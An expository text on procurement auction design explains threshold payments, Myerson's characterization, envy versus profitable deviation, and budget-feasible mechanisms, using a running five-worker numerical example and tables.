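Singer states the general result for procurement, where each worker has one private cost and the buyer either selects the worker or doesn't. Singer credits it to Myerson, although *Incentive Compatible Single-parameter Mechanisms Revisited* (2022) cites later works for the version in which honesty is best whatever the others bid, starting with Archer and Tardos in 2001. The theorem covers auctions that pay nothing to workers who are not selected. In such an auction, honest bidding is a dominant strategy if and only if:

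1. Selection is *monotone*. If the buyer selects a worker who bids *b*, the buyer also selects that worker at any lower bid, with the other bids unchanged.
2. Each selected worker receives their threshold, which Singer defines as the infimum of the bids at which the buyer would not select them.

The infimum of a set of numbers is the largest number that none of them falls below. Singer uses it because there may be no lowest losing bid. If A wins ties at 18 and loses with any bid above 18, there is no lowest losing bid because there is no smallest number above 18. The infimum of the losing bids is 18.

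A buyer who wants to use threshold payments needs only the "if" half, and its proof is nearly complete already. With everyone else's bids fixed, monotone selection means that if a worker wins with a bid of 12, they also win with any lower bid. There is therefore some point *t* below which all their bids win and above which all their bids lose. The second condition makes the payment equal to *t*. As at the start of this section, the worker can't change the price, and their bid decides only whether they take it. The two cases, *c* below *t* and *c* above *t*, complete the proof.

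This argument holds for any monotone selection rule, even if the buyer prefers workers with more experience or refuses to hire two people from the same firm. It also holds whatever the other four bids are, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy and not merely an equilibrium.

The proof also shows that an honest worker never loses money, because the worker gets the larger of *t* − *c* and 0.

If the buyer would select a worker at any bid, the threshold *t* doesn't exist. Nisan's version of the theorem then allows any payment that doesn't depend on the worker's own bid. In procurement, this could leave the worker with a job that pays less than it costs them, unless the buyer has a cap and the worker can stay out of the auction.

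Paying unselected workers nothing is mainly a simplifying convention. If the buyer gave all five workers an extra dollar for turning up, nobody's best bid would change. Nisan notes that adding any amount to a worker's payment doesn't affect honesty if the amount depends only on the other workers' bids.

The "only if" half rules out every other payment, since any departure from the threshold gives some worker a reason to bid dishonestly. Another version of the theorem covers work that can be divided, where a bid affects how much work a worker gets. Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) proves this version by comparing an honest bid with slightly higher and slightly lower ones. It also says that a parallel theorem holds for Bayes-Nash equilibrium, using each bidder's average chance of winning instead of whether they are selected.

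### What goes wrong when selection is not monotone

Goldner (2023), in *Myerson's Lemma*, gives the example of an auction that awards the item to the second-highest bidder. This rule isn't monotone, because a winner who raises the bid far enough becomes the highest bidder and loses.

A procurement buyer could make the same mistake by distrusting low bids. Suppose the buyer rejects the lowest of the five bids and hires the next three. If everyone bids honestly, the buyer rejects A and hires B, C and D. When the others bid 14, 16, 18 and 40, A gets a job only with a bid between 14 and 40. If the buyer pays A the highest bid that would still have won, which is 40, A can bid 15 and gain 30 dollars instead of 0.

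Changing the payment won't help. Let *p* be the payment to a worker in A's position who bids 30. If the worker's reservation price is 30, *p* must be at least 30, or the worker would do better to bid 10 and be rejected. If the reservation price is 10, *p* must be at most 10, or the worker would do better to bid 30. No payment meets both conditions, so honest bidding can't be a best response in both cases.

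Paying the rejected worker doesn't help either. If the buyer pays *q* for a losing bid of 10, the same two comparisons require *p* − *q* to be at least 30 and at most 10. Goldner derives this pair of inequalities for any two bids, and they contradict each other whenever the cheaper worker is less likely to be selected.

Even under a sensible-looking rule, a worker can lose the job by bidding less, as with the suspicious buyer. Singer describes a common method for choosing a team on a budget when workers' contributions overlap. The buyer repeatedly adds the worker who contributes most per dollar, then compares the resulting team with the single most valuable worker and takes whichever is worth more. A worker who lowers their bid joins the team earlier, which can change who joins after them and make the whole team less valuable. The buyer may then hire the single worker instead of the team.

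### A posted price that depends on everyone else

If the buyer posts a price of 17 dollars and promises to hire everyone who accepts it, A, B and C accept and the other two workers decline. Each worker does best by answering honestly, because a different answer would mean turning down a profitable job or taking a losing one. The workers don't have to think about each other, and the buyer doesn't need to ask for their reservation prices.

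Vickrey's agency wanted a price like this but could find it only by asking the people who would profit from changing it. Threshold payments avoid this problem by giving each worker a separate price, which the buyer computes from the other workers' bids. A, B and C accept their price of 18, D and E decline theirs of 16, and the buyer fills exactly three jobs without knowing anyone's costs beforehand.

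Honest bidding is a best response because a worker's own bid has no effect on the worker's price. Many other prices have this property. For example, the buyer could offer each worker the average of the other four bids, which is 22 dollars for A, 21 for B, 20.50 for C, 20 for D and 14.50 for E. Honest bidding would still be a dominant strategy, but four workers would accept and the buyer wanted three. The threshold is the price at which the workers who choose to accept are the same ones the buyer's rule selects.

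Nisan's general description of honest auctions has the same two parts. A bidder's report can affect the payment only by changing the outcome, and the outcome has to be the one the bidder likes best at those prices. With only one bidder, there are no other bids to compute a price from. Myerson found that a seller facing a single buyer should name a price. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 and the object is worth nothing to the seller, the best price is 50. The seller then sells half the time and earns 25 on average.

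Recent procurement designs also use threshold prices. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark auction, a platform knows how much each producer's work is worth and hires the producer with the largest difference between worth and bid. If a producer's work is worth 90 cents and the best rival offers a difference of 30 cents, the producer's price is 60 cents. In another of their designs, the platform keeps basing prices on early estimates but selects producers using newer ones. A producer's bid can't change its price, but it can influence what the platform learns and whom it selects later, so honest bidding is only approximately best.

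Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, apply threshold payments to a buyer of data who also decides how much to buy. When the buyer knows the quality of each seller's data, it multiplies each seller's price per sample by a measure of how noisy the samples are, and the lowest score wins. Suppose the winner asks for 3 dollars per sample and has a noise measure of 2, for a score of 6, while the next-best score is 8. The winner receives 8 ÷ 2 = 4 dollars per sample. The number of samples also depends on the next-best score, not the winner's bid, so the winner can't exaggerate its price to sell less at a better rate, or understate it to sell more.

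With a threshold price, unlike a posted one, the worker has to bid before seeing the price and trust the buyer to compute it properly. Vickrey suggested showing the winner the bid that set the price. Explaining the auction differently can also help. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022), which studies systems that assign applicants to institutions, recommends describing them in two steps. The first uses only the other applicants' reports to work out a menu of institutions the applicant could have, and the second uses the applicant's own report to pick the favourite from that menu.

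In the example with five workers, the buyer could tell C: "Your price is the third lowest of the other four bids. If you bid below it, you get a job at that price. Otherwise, you don't." The rule is the same as before, but C can now see that the other bids set the price and that a bid of 16 only determines whether C gets a job at that price.

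## When does copying another worker's bid pay?

A quick way to look for trouble in a payment rule is to let each worker try the bids that the others have made. Suppose everyone else bids honestly. Worker *i* gains by copying worker *j* if

*g*ᵢ(*c*ⱼ, *c*₋ᵢ; *c*ᵢ) > *g*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ, *c*₋ᵢ; *c*ᵢ)

The right-hand side is *i*'s gain from an honest bid. The left-hand side is *i*'s gain when the buyer reruns the whole auction with *i*'s bid changed to *c*ⱼ, which may change both the selection and the payments.

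D would lose 2 dollars by copying B's bid of 14. B receives 18 dollars under threshold payments, which would just cover D's reservation price of 18, but D's lower bid would bring the price down to C's 16.

This table shows what each worker gains under threshold payments by copying each other worker's bid. If the copied bid creates a tie for the last job, the cell gives the gain both if the worker gets the job and if they don't.

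| Worker | Honest gain | Copies A (10) | Copies B (14) | Copies C (16) | Copies D (18) | Copies E (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | – | 8 | 8 | 8 or 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 or 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 or 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 or 0 | – | 0 |
| E | 0 | −24 | −24 | −24 or 0 | 0 | – |

No copy beats the honest gain, as the proof for threshold payments guarantees.

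Other payment rules can fail the test because the payment rises with the worker's own bid, is higher than the threshold, or is lower than the threshold.

### A payment that rises with the worker's own bid

Suppose the buyer hires the three lowest bidders and pays each of them the highest winning bid. If everyone bids honestly, that is C's bid of 16 dollars. A gains 6 dollars, B gains 2 and C gains nothing, and the buyer spends 48 dollars instead of 54.

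The saving depends on C bidding honestly. C can bid 17.99, a cent less than D, and keep the job. That makes 17.99 the highest winning bid, so C gains 1.99. A or B could do the same, which would raise A's gain from 6 to 7.99 or B's from 2 to 3.99. This is why Vickrey chose the first rejected bid over the last accepted one.

Only one of the three has to raise the price. Once C bids 17.99, A and B also receive 17.99 without changing their own bids. Each would prefer that another worker raise it, because whoever bids 17.99 loses the job if D bids 17.

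Bidding a cent less than D works better than copying D exactly. If C bids 18, C ties with D and has an even chance of gaining 2 dollars, which is better than nothing. If A bids 18, A gains 8 dollars half the time, or 4 on average, but an honest bid would have brought 6. A test that allowed only exact copies would show that C can gain by bidding dishonestly but not that A can, so it should also allow a bid just under someone else's.

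Copying another worker's bid is more tempting under pay-as-bid, where an honest bid gains a worker nothing. A can gain 6 by copying C's bid of 16, or 7.99 by bidding 17.99. B can gain 3.99 and C can gain 1.99 by bidding 17.99. One worker's higher bid doesn't help the others, so all three have a reason to raise their own.

Both rules fail because two bids can each win the job but bring different payments. A worker whose honest bid brings the lower payment will make the other bid instead.

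### A payment above the threshold

The buyer could stop workers from influencing the price by fixing it in advance. Suppose the buyer posts a price of 20 dollars and gives the jobs to the three lowest bidders. With honest bids, A gains 10 dollars, B gains 6 and C gains 4.

D would also like a job at 20 dollars. D's threshold is 16, so D can copy B's bid of 14, take C's place and gain 2 dollars.

C then wants to undercut D, and a low bid doesn't reduce C's pay, because the price doesn't depend on C's bid. A and B have to follow or risk losing their jobs. The bidding naturally ends with A, B, C and D all making the lowest bid the buyer allows, and a lottery decides which three of them work. E stays out, since the job would cost E 20 dollars more than it pays.

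The buyer now pays 60 dollars and learns almost nothing from the bids. Each of the four workers gets a job three times in four, so the workers' total cost averages 43.50 dollars, compared with 40 if A, B and C did the work.

A posted price causes this problem when the buyer also uses the bids to decide who gets the jobs. If the buyer instead hires everyone who accepts the price, a worker has no one to undercut.

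### The second term in the budget payment

The same mistake is harder to see in an auction with a budget. In Singer's rule for identical jobs, the buyer has a budget *B* and wants to hire as many workers as possible. The buyer finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th-lowest bid is at most *B*/*k*, then hires the *k* lowest bidders.

The buyer has a budget of 60 dollars. The third-lowest bid is 16, which is less than 60/3 = 20, and the fourth-lowest is 18, which is more than 60/4 = 15. So *k* is 3 and the buyer hires A, B and C.

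Paying each of them *B*/*k* = 20 dollars uses up the budget exactly, and nobody who gets a job bid more than 20. But D can bid 15, get hired with A and B, receive 20 dollars and gain 2.

C can't win the job back at a profit. If C also bid 15 or less, the four lowest bids would all be at most 60/4 = 15, so the buyer would hire four workers at 15 dollars each and C would lose a dollar. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for D to bid 15 while everyone else bids honestly. In this equilibrium, D does the work at a cost of 18 dollars, while C would have done it at a cost of 16.

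The correct payment is the smaller of the budget share *B*/*k* and the lowest rejected bid. Here it is min(20, 18) = 18 dollars, which leaves 6 dollars of the budget unspent. D then loses 2 dollars by undercutting C, as it does without a budget.

We can check that 18 is the threshold by raising A's bid. Below 18, A is one of the three lowest bidders and asks for less than 20, so A gets a job. Above 18, A falls behind B, C and D into fourth place, where the limit is 15, so A gets no job.

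The budget share matters when the next bid is high. If D's reservation price were 25 dollars, paying A, B and C the next bid would cost 75 dollars in total. A's threshold would then be 20 dollars. If A bid 21, A would rank third, where the limit is 20, and the buyer would hire only B and C.

An early version of Singer's paper, written with Christos Papadimitriou, points out that the rule fails without the second term. In its example, the budget is 10 dollars and three workers have costs of 3, just under 5, and exactly 5. The buyer hires the first two at 5 dollars each, and the third is supposed to profit by undercutting the second.

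The example doesn't quite work, because the third worker would receive 5 dollars for work that costs 5. It works with costs of 3, 4 and 4.50 dollars. The buyer again hires the first two, since 4.50 is more than 10/3, but the third worker can bid 3.90, receive 5 dollars and gain 50 cents.

*Selling Privacy at Auction* uses the same kind of payment for an analyst who buys personal data with a fixed grant. Each seller gives up more privacy when more people sell, so a person's cost depends on the number of sellers. The second term is therefore what selling would cost the next person in line at the current number of sellers.

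### A payment below the threshold

Suppose the buyer pays all three winners the median winning bid, as some buyers have done in real auctions. If all three bid honestly, the median is B's bid of 14 dollars. A gains 4 dollars, B gains nothing, and C loses 2 dollars because the work costs C 16 dollars.

C would do better to copy E's bid of 40 and lose the auction. The buyer would then hire D in C's place, still at 14 dollars, and D would lose 4 dollars. So D also has a reason to bid high, and the third job keeps going to someone who loses money at that price.

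The median rule also lets some winners raise their pay. If A copies C's 16, the winning bids are 14, 16 and 16, the median rises to 16, and A gains 6 instead of 4. B can gain 2 instead of nothing in the same way. A fixed price of 15 for the three lowest bidders would remove this opportunity, but C would still lose a dollar and want to withdraw.

In a selling auction, the equivalent mistake is to charge a winner more than the threshold. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham (2002) give an example with two items, *a* and *b*, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, which studies auctions where bidders want particular sets of items. Red bids 10 for *a*, Green bids 19 for both, and Blue bids 8 for *b*.

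The seller uses a fast method that ranks bids by the amount offered per item. Red ranks first with 10, Green second with 9.50, and Blue third with 8. Red gets *a*, which rules out Green, and then Blue gets *b*.

A standard formula, due to the economist Edward Clarke, charges each winner for the loss their presence causes the others. Without Red, Green would have won and gained 19. With Red, the only other winner is Blue, who gains 8. So Red owes 19 − 8 = 11 dollars for an item worth 10, and would have done better to bid 9 and lose.

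Red's threshold is 9.50, the bid at which Red would drop behind Green. Clarke's formula would give the threshold if the seller always chose the winners with the highest total value for the items. But the fast method rejects Green's bid of 19 and accepts two bids that total 18. So a buyer or seller has to compute thresholds from the selection rule in use, even when that rule is a faster substitute for a better one.

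### Why only the threshold works

According to a theorem that Singer credits to Myerson, threshold payments are both necessary and sufficient for honest bidding to be a dominant strategy. The proof of necessity uses the three faults, but a rule has to pass the test for every possible list of reservation prices, not just one.

Suppose the buyer hires the three lowest bidders and pays each 17 dollars. A, B and C gain 7, 3 and 1 dollars. D and E would lose money by undercutting, and no winner can raise the price, so honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium for these five workers. But if D's reservation price were 16.50 dollars, D could undercut C and gain 50 cents.

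For the proof, fix the other four bids and let *t* be the worker's threshold. Assume that selection is monotone, losers receive nothing, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, and the worker's reservation price could be any amount.

Suppose bids of 12 and 15 are both below *t* and would both win the job. If the buyer paid more for a bid of 15, a worker with a reservation price of 12 would bid 15, and if the buyer paid more for a bid of 12, a worker with a reservation price of 15 would bid 12. So every winning bid must bring the same payment, *p*.

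If *p* were more than *t*, a worker whose reservation price lies between them would lose with an honest bid but win a profitable job by bidding below *t*. D is in this position when the buyer pays 20 dollars and D's threshold is 16.

If *p* were less than *t*, a worker whose reservation price was between *p* and *t* would win with an honest bid and lose money, and would do better to bid above *t*. C is in this position when the buyer pays 14 or 15 dollars and C's threshold is 18. This leaves only *p* = *t*.

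Lehmann and colleagues use the same two comparisons for selling auctions, with the directions reversed. Garg's *EconCSLib* (2026) includes a proof of their truthfulness result in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer checks step by step. That result covers sufficiency, the half a buyer relies on.

The proof of necessity works only if a reservation price between *p* and *t* is possible. Suppose reservation prices and bids come only in whole dollars, and A wins ties. A wins with a bid of 18 and loses with a bid of 19. Any payment from 18 to 19 dollars would keep A honest, because no worker has a reservation price strictly between 18 and 19.

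The proof also needs the assumption that losers receive nothing. *Lower Bound for Envy-Free and Truthful Makespan Approximation on Related Machines* (2011) gives the general formula for dividing work among machines whose owners each have a private cost per unit. If *w*(*b*) is the amount of work an owner gets with a bid of *b*, and the other bids are fixed, honest bidding is best only if *w* never rises with the bid and the payment is

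*p*(*b*) = *h* + *b* · *w*(*b*) − ∫₀ᵇ *w*(*u*) d*u*

where *h* can depend on the other bids but not on the worker's own.

With a single job, *w* is 1 for bids below the threshold *t* and 0 for bids above it. A winner who bids *b* receives *h* + *b* − *b* = *h*, and a loser receives *h* − *t*. Honest bidding determines only the difference between the two payments, which must be *t*.

If the buyer also promises that no honest worker will lose money, a loser's payment can't be negative, so *h* has to be at least *t*. The cheapest choice is *h* = *t*, which pays winners their threshold and losers nothing. For a given selection rule, any cheaper payment either breaks the promise or gives some worker a reason to lie.

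### Envy and deviation

In economics, worker *i* *envies* worker *j* if *i* would prefer *j*'s job and payment, or lack of them, to *i*'s own. Measuring envy requires only the results of one auction, while the copying test requires a second run with a different bid.

*Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026), on assigning bundles of items, defines both ideas with a margin of error. A rule is approximately honest if a false report improves a person's outcome by at most a small amount after the rule has recomputed everything. It is approximately envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own by more than that amount in the allocation as it stands.

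A worker can have a profitable deviation without envying anyone. When the buyer pays each winner the highest winning bid, A, B and C all receive 16 dollars, and neither D nor E wants the job at that price, so nobody envies anyone. But A, B and C can each gain 1.99 dollars by bidding 17.99.

*Envy, Regret, and Social Welfare Loss* (Colini-Baldeschi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with two bidders who value an item at 10 and 8 dollars. The first bids 10, wins and pays 10. The winner has no reason to envy the other bidder, who got nothing, but could have saved almost 2 dollars by bidding just over 8.

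A worker can also envy others when no worker can gain by changing their bid. Suppose the buyer thinks D is less experienced and adds 5 dollars to D's bid when ranking the workers. D's bid of 18 dollars then counts as 23, so A, B and C each have a threshold of 23 dollars and receive that amount. D envies them because D would gain 5 dollars from the same deal.

But D can't get that deal. If D copies C's bid of 16, it counts as 21 and D still loses. D gets a job only by bidding under 11, and then receives 11 dollars for work that costs 18. Because the selection rule is monotone and the buyer pays thresholds, bidding honestly is still D's best choice, even if the result looks unfair to D.

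Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe a version with one item and two bidders, who each bid 3 dollars. The minimum price is 1 dollar for the first bidder and 5 dollars for the second. The first bidder gets the item for 1 dollar. The second envies the first by 2 dollars but could get the item only by paying 5.

When the buyer treats the five workers alike and pays thresholds, neither problem arises. Every winner receives the lowest rejected bid, so no loser would want a job at that price and no winner receives more than another. *Selling Privacy at Auction* shows that 54 dollars is also the least a buyer can pay for three jobs without envy while keeping honest bidding a dominant strategy and ensuring that honest workers never lose money.

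To see why, suppose some rule meets these conditions and pays A, B and C only 17 dollars each. If A's reservation price rises to 17.50 and the rule still hires A, it has to pay A at least 17.50. But then A would bid 17.50 even with a reservation price of 10, to get the higher payment. So the rule has to drop A and hire D or E, who needs at least 18 dollars. To avoid envy, it has to pay the other two winners just as much. But then A, who would work for 17.50, envies all three winners, so no such rule exists.

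In some auctions envy does measure the gain from deviating. In the usual auctions for advertising slots on a web page, the highest bidder gets the best slot, the next gets the second-best, and so on. Under the *generalized second-price* rule, each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click.

Suppose two ad slots bring 100 and 80 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 6 and 2 dollars. If all bid honestly, the top advertiser pays 6 dollars a click and gains (10 − 6) × 100 = 400 dollars. The second advertiser pays 2 dollars a click. With that slot and price, the top advertiser would gain (10 − 2) × 80 = 640 dollars, so its envy is 240 dollars. It can get the same slot and price by bidding 5 dollars.

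Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that in a large class of these auctions, the most an advertiser can gain by changing their bid is never more than their envy, and equals it when all the bids differ. One condition is that an advertiser's own bid doesn't enter the price, which excludes pay-as-bid auctions. The result is useful because a website can compute envy from a single auction, while searching directly for profitable deviations requires rerunning the auction with many different bids. Outside this class, they could only use envy as a predictor of the gain, and it had some success on bidding data from a large online publisher.

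When there are many workers, a worker who envies another also tends to gain by copying that worker's bid. If one more bid hardly affects anyone else, a worker who copies *j* will end up with nearly what *j* has. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish turned this into a theorem, which *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) restates. If a rule leaves no envy among people it treats alike, the average gain from a false report shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

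Suppose 500 workers have reservation prices spaced 10 cents apart, from $0.10 to $50, and the buyer wants 300 of them. If the buyer pays the highest winning bid, the price is $30 and the next bid is $30.10, so a winner can raise the price by only 9 cents and still win.

If the buyer instead pays a flat 32 dollars to the 300 lowest bidders, the workers with reservation prices from 30.10 to 31.90 envy the winners and have a reason to undercut them. A bigger market doesn't reduce this incentive, because the price stays well above the last winner's reservation price.

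A buyer with hundreds of workers might therefore settle for paying the highest winning bid. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) objects that such guarantees limit each person's gain separately and then assume that everyone will accept a nearly best report. A worker may not bother to change a bid for nine cents, but one who does has no reason to bid honestly. Threshold payments avoid this problem but cost the buyer 10 cents more per worker.

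The last table applies each rule to the five workers with three jobs. The deviations start from honest bids by everyone.

| Rule | A, B and C receive | Who envies whom | Profitable deviations | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 18 each | Nobody | None | – |
| Threshold, with 5 dollars added to D's bid in the ranking | 23 each | D envies A, B and C | None | – |
| Highest winning bid | 16 each | Nobody | A, B or C bids 17.99 | 1.99 for any of them |
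| Pay-as-bid | 10, 14 and 16 | A envies B and C; B envies C | A, B or C bids 17.99 | 7.99 for A, 3.99 for B, 1.99 for C |
| Fixed price of 20 | 20 each | D envies A, B and C | D bids 14 | 2 |
| Budget of 60, paying *B*/*k* | 20 each | D envies A, B and C | D bids 15 | 2 |
| Budget of 60, paying min(*B*/*k*, next bid) | 18 each | Nobody | None | – |
| Fixed price of 17 | 17 each | Nobody | None, unless D's reservation price is between 16 and 17 | – |
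| Median winning bid | 14 each | C envies D and E | A or B bids 16; C bids 40 | 2 for any of them |

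## How is the threshold found when selection is more complicated?

When the buyer takes the three lowest bids, each threshold is one of the other bids. For other monotone rules, Singer notes that the buyer can find each threshold by binary search. To find A's threshold, the buyer reruns the selection with A's bid set to a middle value, tries a higher value if A still gets a job and a lower one if not, and repeats. Starting from a range of 0 to 100 dollars, ten reruns locate the threshold to within 10 cents.

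A fixed budget makes things harder, because the payments then limit whom the buyer can select.

### Why the obvious budget rule overspends

Suppose the buyer has 60 dollars and wants to hire as many of the five workers as possible. The obvious rule is to accept the lowest bids until the money runs out. The bids of A, B, C and D add up to 58 dollars, so all four are hired.

A, B and C could each have bid up to 18 dollars and kept the job, and D could have bid up to 20. The buyer therefore owes threshold payments of 3 × 18 + 20 = 74 dollars but has only 60.

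Singer has a more extreme example. One worker's reservation price equals the whole budget, and everyone else would work for almost nothing. The buyer hires all the cheap workers, but each of them could have asked for nearly the whole budget and still been hired. With ten cheap workers and a budget of 60 dollars, the buyer owes almost 600 dollars.

The buyer needs a different selection rule, one whose thresholds never add up to more than the budget. Reducing the payments under the current rule wouldn't work, because any payment other than the threshold gives some worker a reason to lie.

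For some purchases no such rule works well. In another of Singer's examples, the buyer wants a corkscrew and some bottles of wine, and the wine is worthless without the corkscrew. A rule that guarantees any fixed fraction of the best possible result must buy the corkscrew whenever its owner asks for less than the budget. The owner's threshold is then the whole budget, which leaves nothing for wine. *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Chen, Gravin and Lu, 2010) gives a similar case with a route made of two links. The buyer has 1 dollar and needs both links, so each owner has a threshold of 1 dollar even if the links cost nothing to provide.

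### The proportional-share rule

Budgeted hiring works better when no single worker is indispensable. Given a budget of *B*, Singer's proportional-share rule for identical jobs hires the *k* lowest bidders and pays each the smaller of *B*/*k* and the next-lowest bid. With a budget of 60 dollars, it hires workers A, B and C at 18 dollars each. The total never exceeds the budget because each of the *k* workers receives at most *B*/*k*.

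*Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing*, by Anari, Goel and Nikzad, describes essentially the same rule as a falling price. The buyer starts with a high price and lowers it until the budget covers everyone still willing to work. At 20 dollars, A, B, C and D are all willing and would cost 80 dollars. Just below 18 dollars, D drops out, the other three cost 54 dollars, and the price stops falling. If D's reservation price were 25 dollars, D would drop out just below that price, and the price would stop at 20 dollars.

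If the buyer had known the reservation prices, it could have hired four workers for 58 dollars instead of three for 54. Singer proved that the rule always hires at least half as many workers as a buyer with that knowledge could. To see why, suppose such a buyer could hire ten workers for 60 dollars, but the rule hires only four. The fifth-lowest reservation price must then be above 60/5 = 12 dollars. The fifth to tenth workers would cost more than 6 × 12 = 72 dollars, so no buyer could have hired all ten for 60 dollars.

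Singer also showed that no rule that keeps honest bidding dominant and stays within the budget can guarantee more than half. Suppose every worker has a reservation price of 31 dollars and the buyer has 60. The buyer can afford only one worker, and has to hire someone for the guarantee to mean anything. Say the buyer hires A.

Suppose A's reservation price is 20 instead. Selection is monotone, so A still gets the job. A would also have got it with a bid of 31, so A's threshold is at least 31. Paying A the threshold leaves the buyer at most 29 dollars, which isn't enough to hire anyone else. A buyer who knew the reservation prices could have hired A and one other worker for 51 dollars.

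There isn't much room for a different rule either. Suppose a rule treats all workers alike, and a hired worker who lowers their bid never causes another hired worker to lose the job. If such a rule hires three people on a budget of 60 dollars, none of them can have bid more than 20. To see why, suppose C is hired with a bid of 21. If A and B lower their bids to 10, all three keep their jobs, so C's threshold is still at least 21. If C then also bids 10, all three have the same bid and therefore the same threshold, so the buyer owes at least 63 dollars, which exceeds the budget.

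### Workers of different value

Suppose the buyer values B's and C's work at 2 points each, A's and D's at 1 each, and E's at 3. The buyer now ranks workers by price per point. B comes first at 7 dollars a point, followed by C at 8, A at 10, E at 13.33 and D at 18.

The buyer goes down this list and calculates each worker's share of the budget by dividing it in proportion to points among that worker and everyone already selected. The worker gets a job if their bid is no more than this share. B and C pass. A brings the total to 5 points, so A's share is 60 × 1/5 = 12 dollars, which covers A's bid of 10. E would bring the total to 8 points and have a share of 60 × 3/8 = 22.50 dollars, which is below E's bid of 40, so the buyer stops.

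The payment per point is the smaller of 60/5 = 12 dollars and E's price of 13.33. A receives 12 dollars, and B and C receive 24 each, which uses the full 60 dollars.

The rule can give a very poor result when one worker is worth far more than the rest. Suppose F offers 100 points for 60 dollars and G offers 1 point for 10 cents. G ranks first, which cuts F's share to 60 × 100/101 = 59.41 dollars. That is less than F's bid, so the buyer hires only G and gets 1 point instead of 100. The buyer therefore also has to consider hiring the most valuable worker alone, without letting that worker's bid change the team used for comparison.

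### When workers' contributions overlap

Now suppose the jobs are door-to-door surveys, and the buyer wants to cover as many street blocks as possible with 60 dollars. A covers 6 blocks, and B covers 7, including 2 of A's. C covers 7 other blocks, D covers 3 more, and E doesn't bid. Economists call the buyer's values *submodular*, which means that the value a worker adds never rises as the team grows.

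At each step, the buyer considers the worker who adds the most new blocks per dollar and hires them if their bid is within their share of the budget. With honest bids, the buyer first hires A, who adds 6 blocks for 10 dollars, and then C, who adds 7 for 16 dollars. B now adds only 5 new blocks for 14 dollars but is still hired. D is not hired, because 18 dollars for 3 blocks is more than D's share of the budget.

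The three workers cover 18 blocks, and A accounts for 6 of them. If the buyer paid each worker their share, A would receive 60 × 6/18 = 20 dollars.

Paying A 20 dollars is too much. If A bids 15, B goes first and C second. A would add only 4 new blocks, for a share of 60 × 4/18 = 13.33 dollars, which is below its bid, so it would not get a job. If A's reservation price were 15, A could therefore bid 10, receive 20 dollars and gain 5. This happens because A's share depends on its rank, which depends on its bid.

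Singer finds the correct threshold by first ranking the other workers without A, which gives B, C and then D. For each place A could take in that order, A's bid has to be low enough to put A ahead of the next worker and within A's share at that place.

| A's place | New blocks A adds | Highest bid that keeps A ahead | A's share | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before B | 6 | 12 | 60 | 12 |
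| Between B and C | 4 | 9.14 | 21.82 | 9.14 |
| Between C and D | 4 | 24 | 13.33 | 13.33 |

A's threshold is the largest number in the last column, 13.33 dollars. With a bid of 13, A loses first place to B but still gets a job after C. The buyer has to check every place because the limits can rise or fall along the list, as A adds fewer new blocks in later places but the next worker charges more for each one.

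The same calculation gives 16.67 dollars for B and 23.33 for C, or 53.33 dollars for all three. That fits the budget, but thresholds can be higher than shares, so in other cases the total might not fit. Singer proved that thresholds stay within a fixed multiple of the shares, and allowed for the difference by calculating shares as if the budget were only about 6 percent of its real size. Chen, Gravin and Lu showed that half the budget is enough. They found that when a worker raises their bid and changes who else gets a job, the team's value can't fall by much.

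They also handle the case where one worker is too valuable to miss. With probability 2/5, the buyer hires the most valuable worker alone and pays them the whole budget. Otherwise, the buyer picks a team using half the budget for the shares. Honest bidding is best whichever way the lottery goes. They give a version without a lottery, which takes the most valuable worker out of the ranking before comparing that worker with the rest.

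Later designs avoid the table of places by lowering each worker's price step by step, an approach that *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (2025) develops for buyers with a strict budget. In *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the buyer starts by offering each worker the whole budget. Each later offer depends on how much the worker would add to the team at that point. Anyone who refuses an offer leaves for good, and the winners receive the last price they accepted. Workers only have to compare each offer with their own reservation price.

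### How much the buyer gives up

Researchers compare these rules by a *factor*, which is the value a buyer who knew every reservation price could get, divided by the value the rule gets in the worst case. A factor of 2 means the rule always gets at least half of what that buyer could. The table uses the results listed by Charalampopoulos and colleagues, updated with a 2026 result by Cui and colleagues.

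| What the buyer values | Best factor without a lottery | Best factor with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions that add up | 3 | 2 |
| Overlapping contributions | 4.45 | 4.3 |
| Overlapping contributions, where an extra worker can do harm | 18.9 | about 12 |

Chen, Gravin and Lu proved that the factor can't be below 1 + √2 (about 2.41) for a rule without a lottery, or below 2 for a rule with one. So the lottery result for separate contributions is the best possible, while the best factor without a lottery is between 2.41 and 3.

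*Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (2019) shows that a factor of 3 is the best possible when the comparison is with a buyer who can also hire a fraction of a worker. The proof resembles Singer's. Suppose three workers each have a reservation price of 31 dollars, the budget is 60 dollars and the rule hires A. If A's reservation price drops to zero, A's threshold is still at least 31 dollars, which leaves at most 29 dollars, too little to hire anyone else. A buyer who can hire fractions would get A for nothing and 60/31 = 1.94 of the other two workers, or 2.94 workers.

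The 18.9 in the last row is 12 + 4√3, and the previous best was 64. An extra worker can do harm, for example by getting in the others' way.

Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2025), in *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations*, study a broader class of values, in which two groups of workers are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In the core of their design, the buyer draws a random list of prices that add up to no more than the budget, one for each worker in a chosen group, and considers only workers who bid no more than their price. Earlier researchers had proved that some way of drawing the prices gets at least half the group's value on average, but finding it could take an impractically long time. The new method is much faster, but its factor grows with the number of workers, though extremely slowly.

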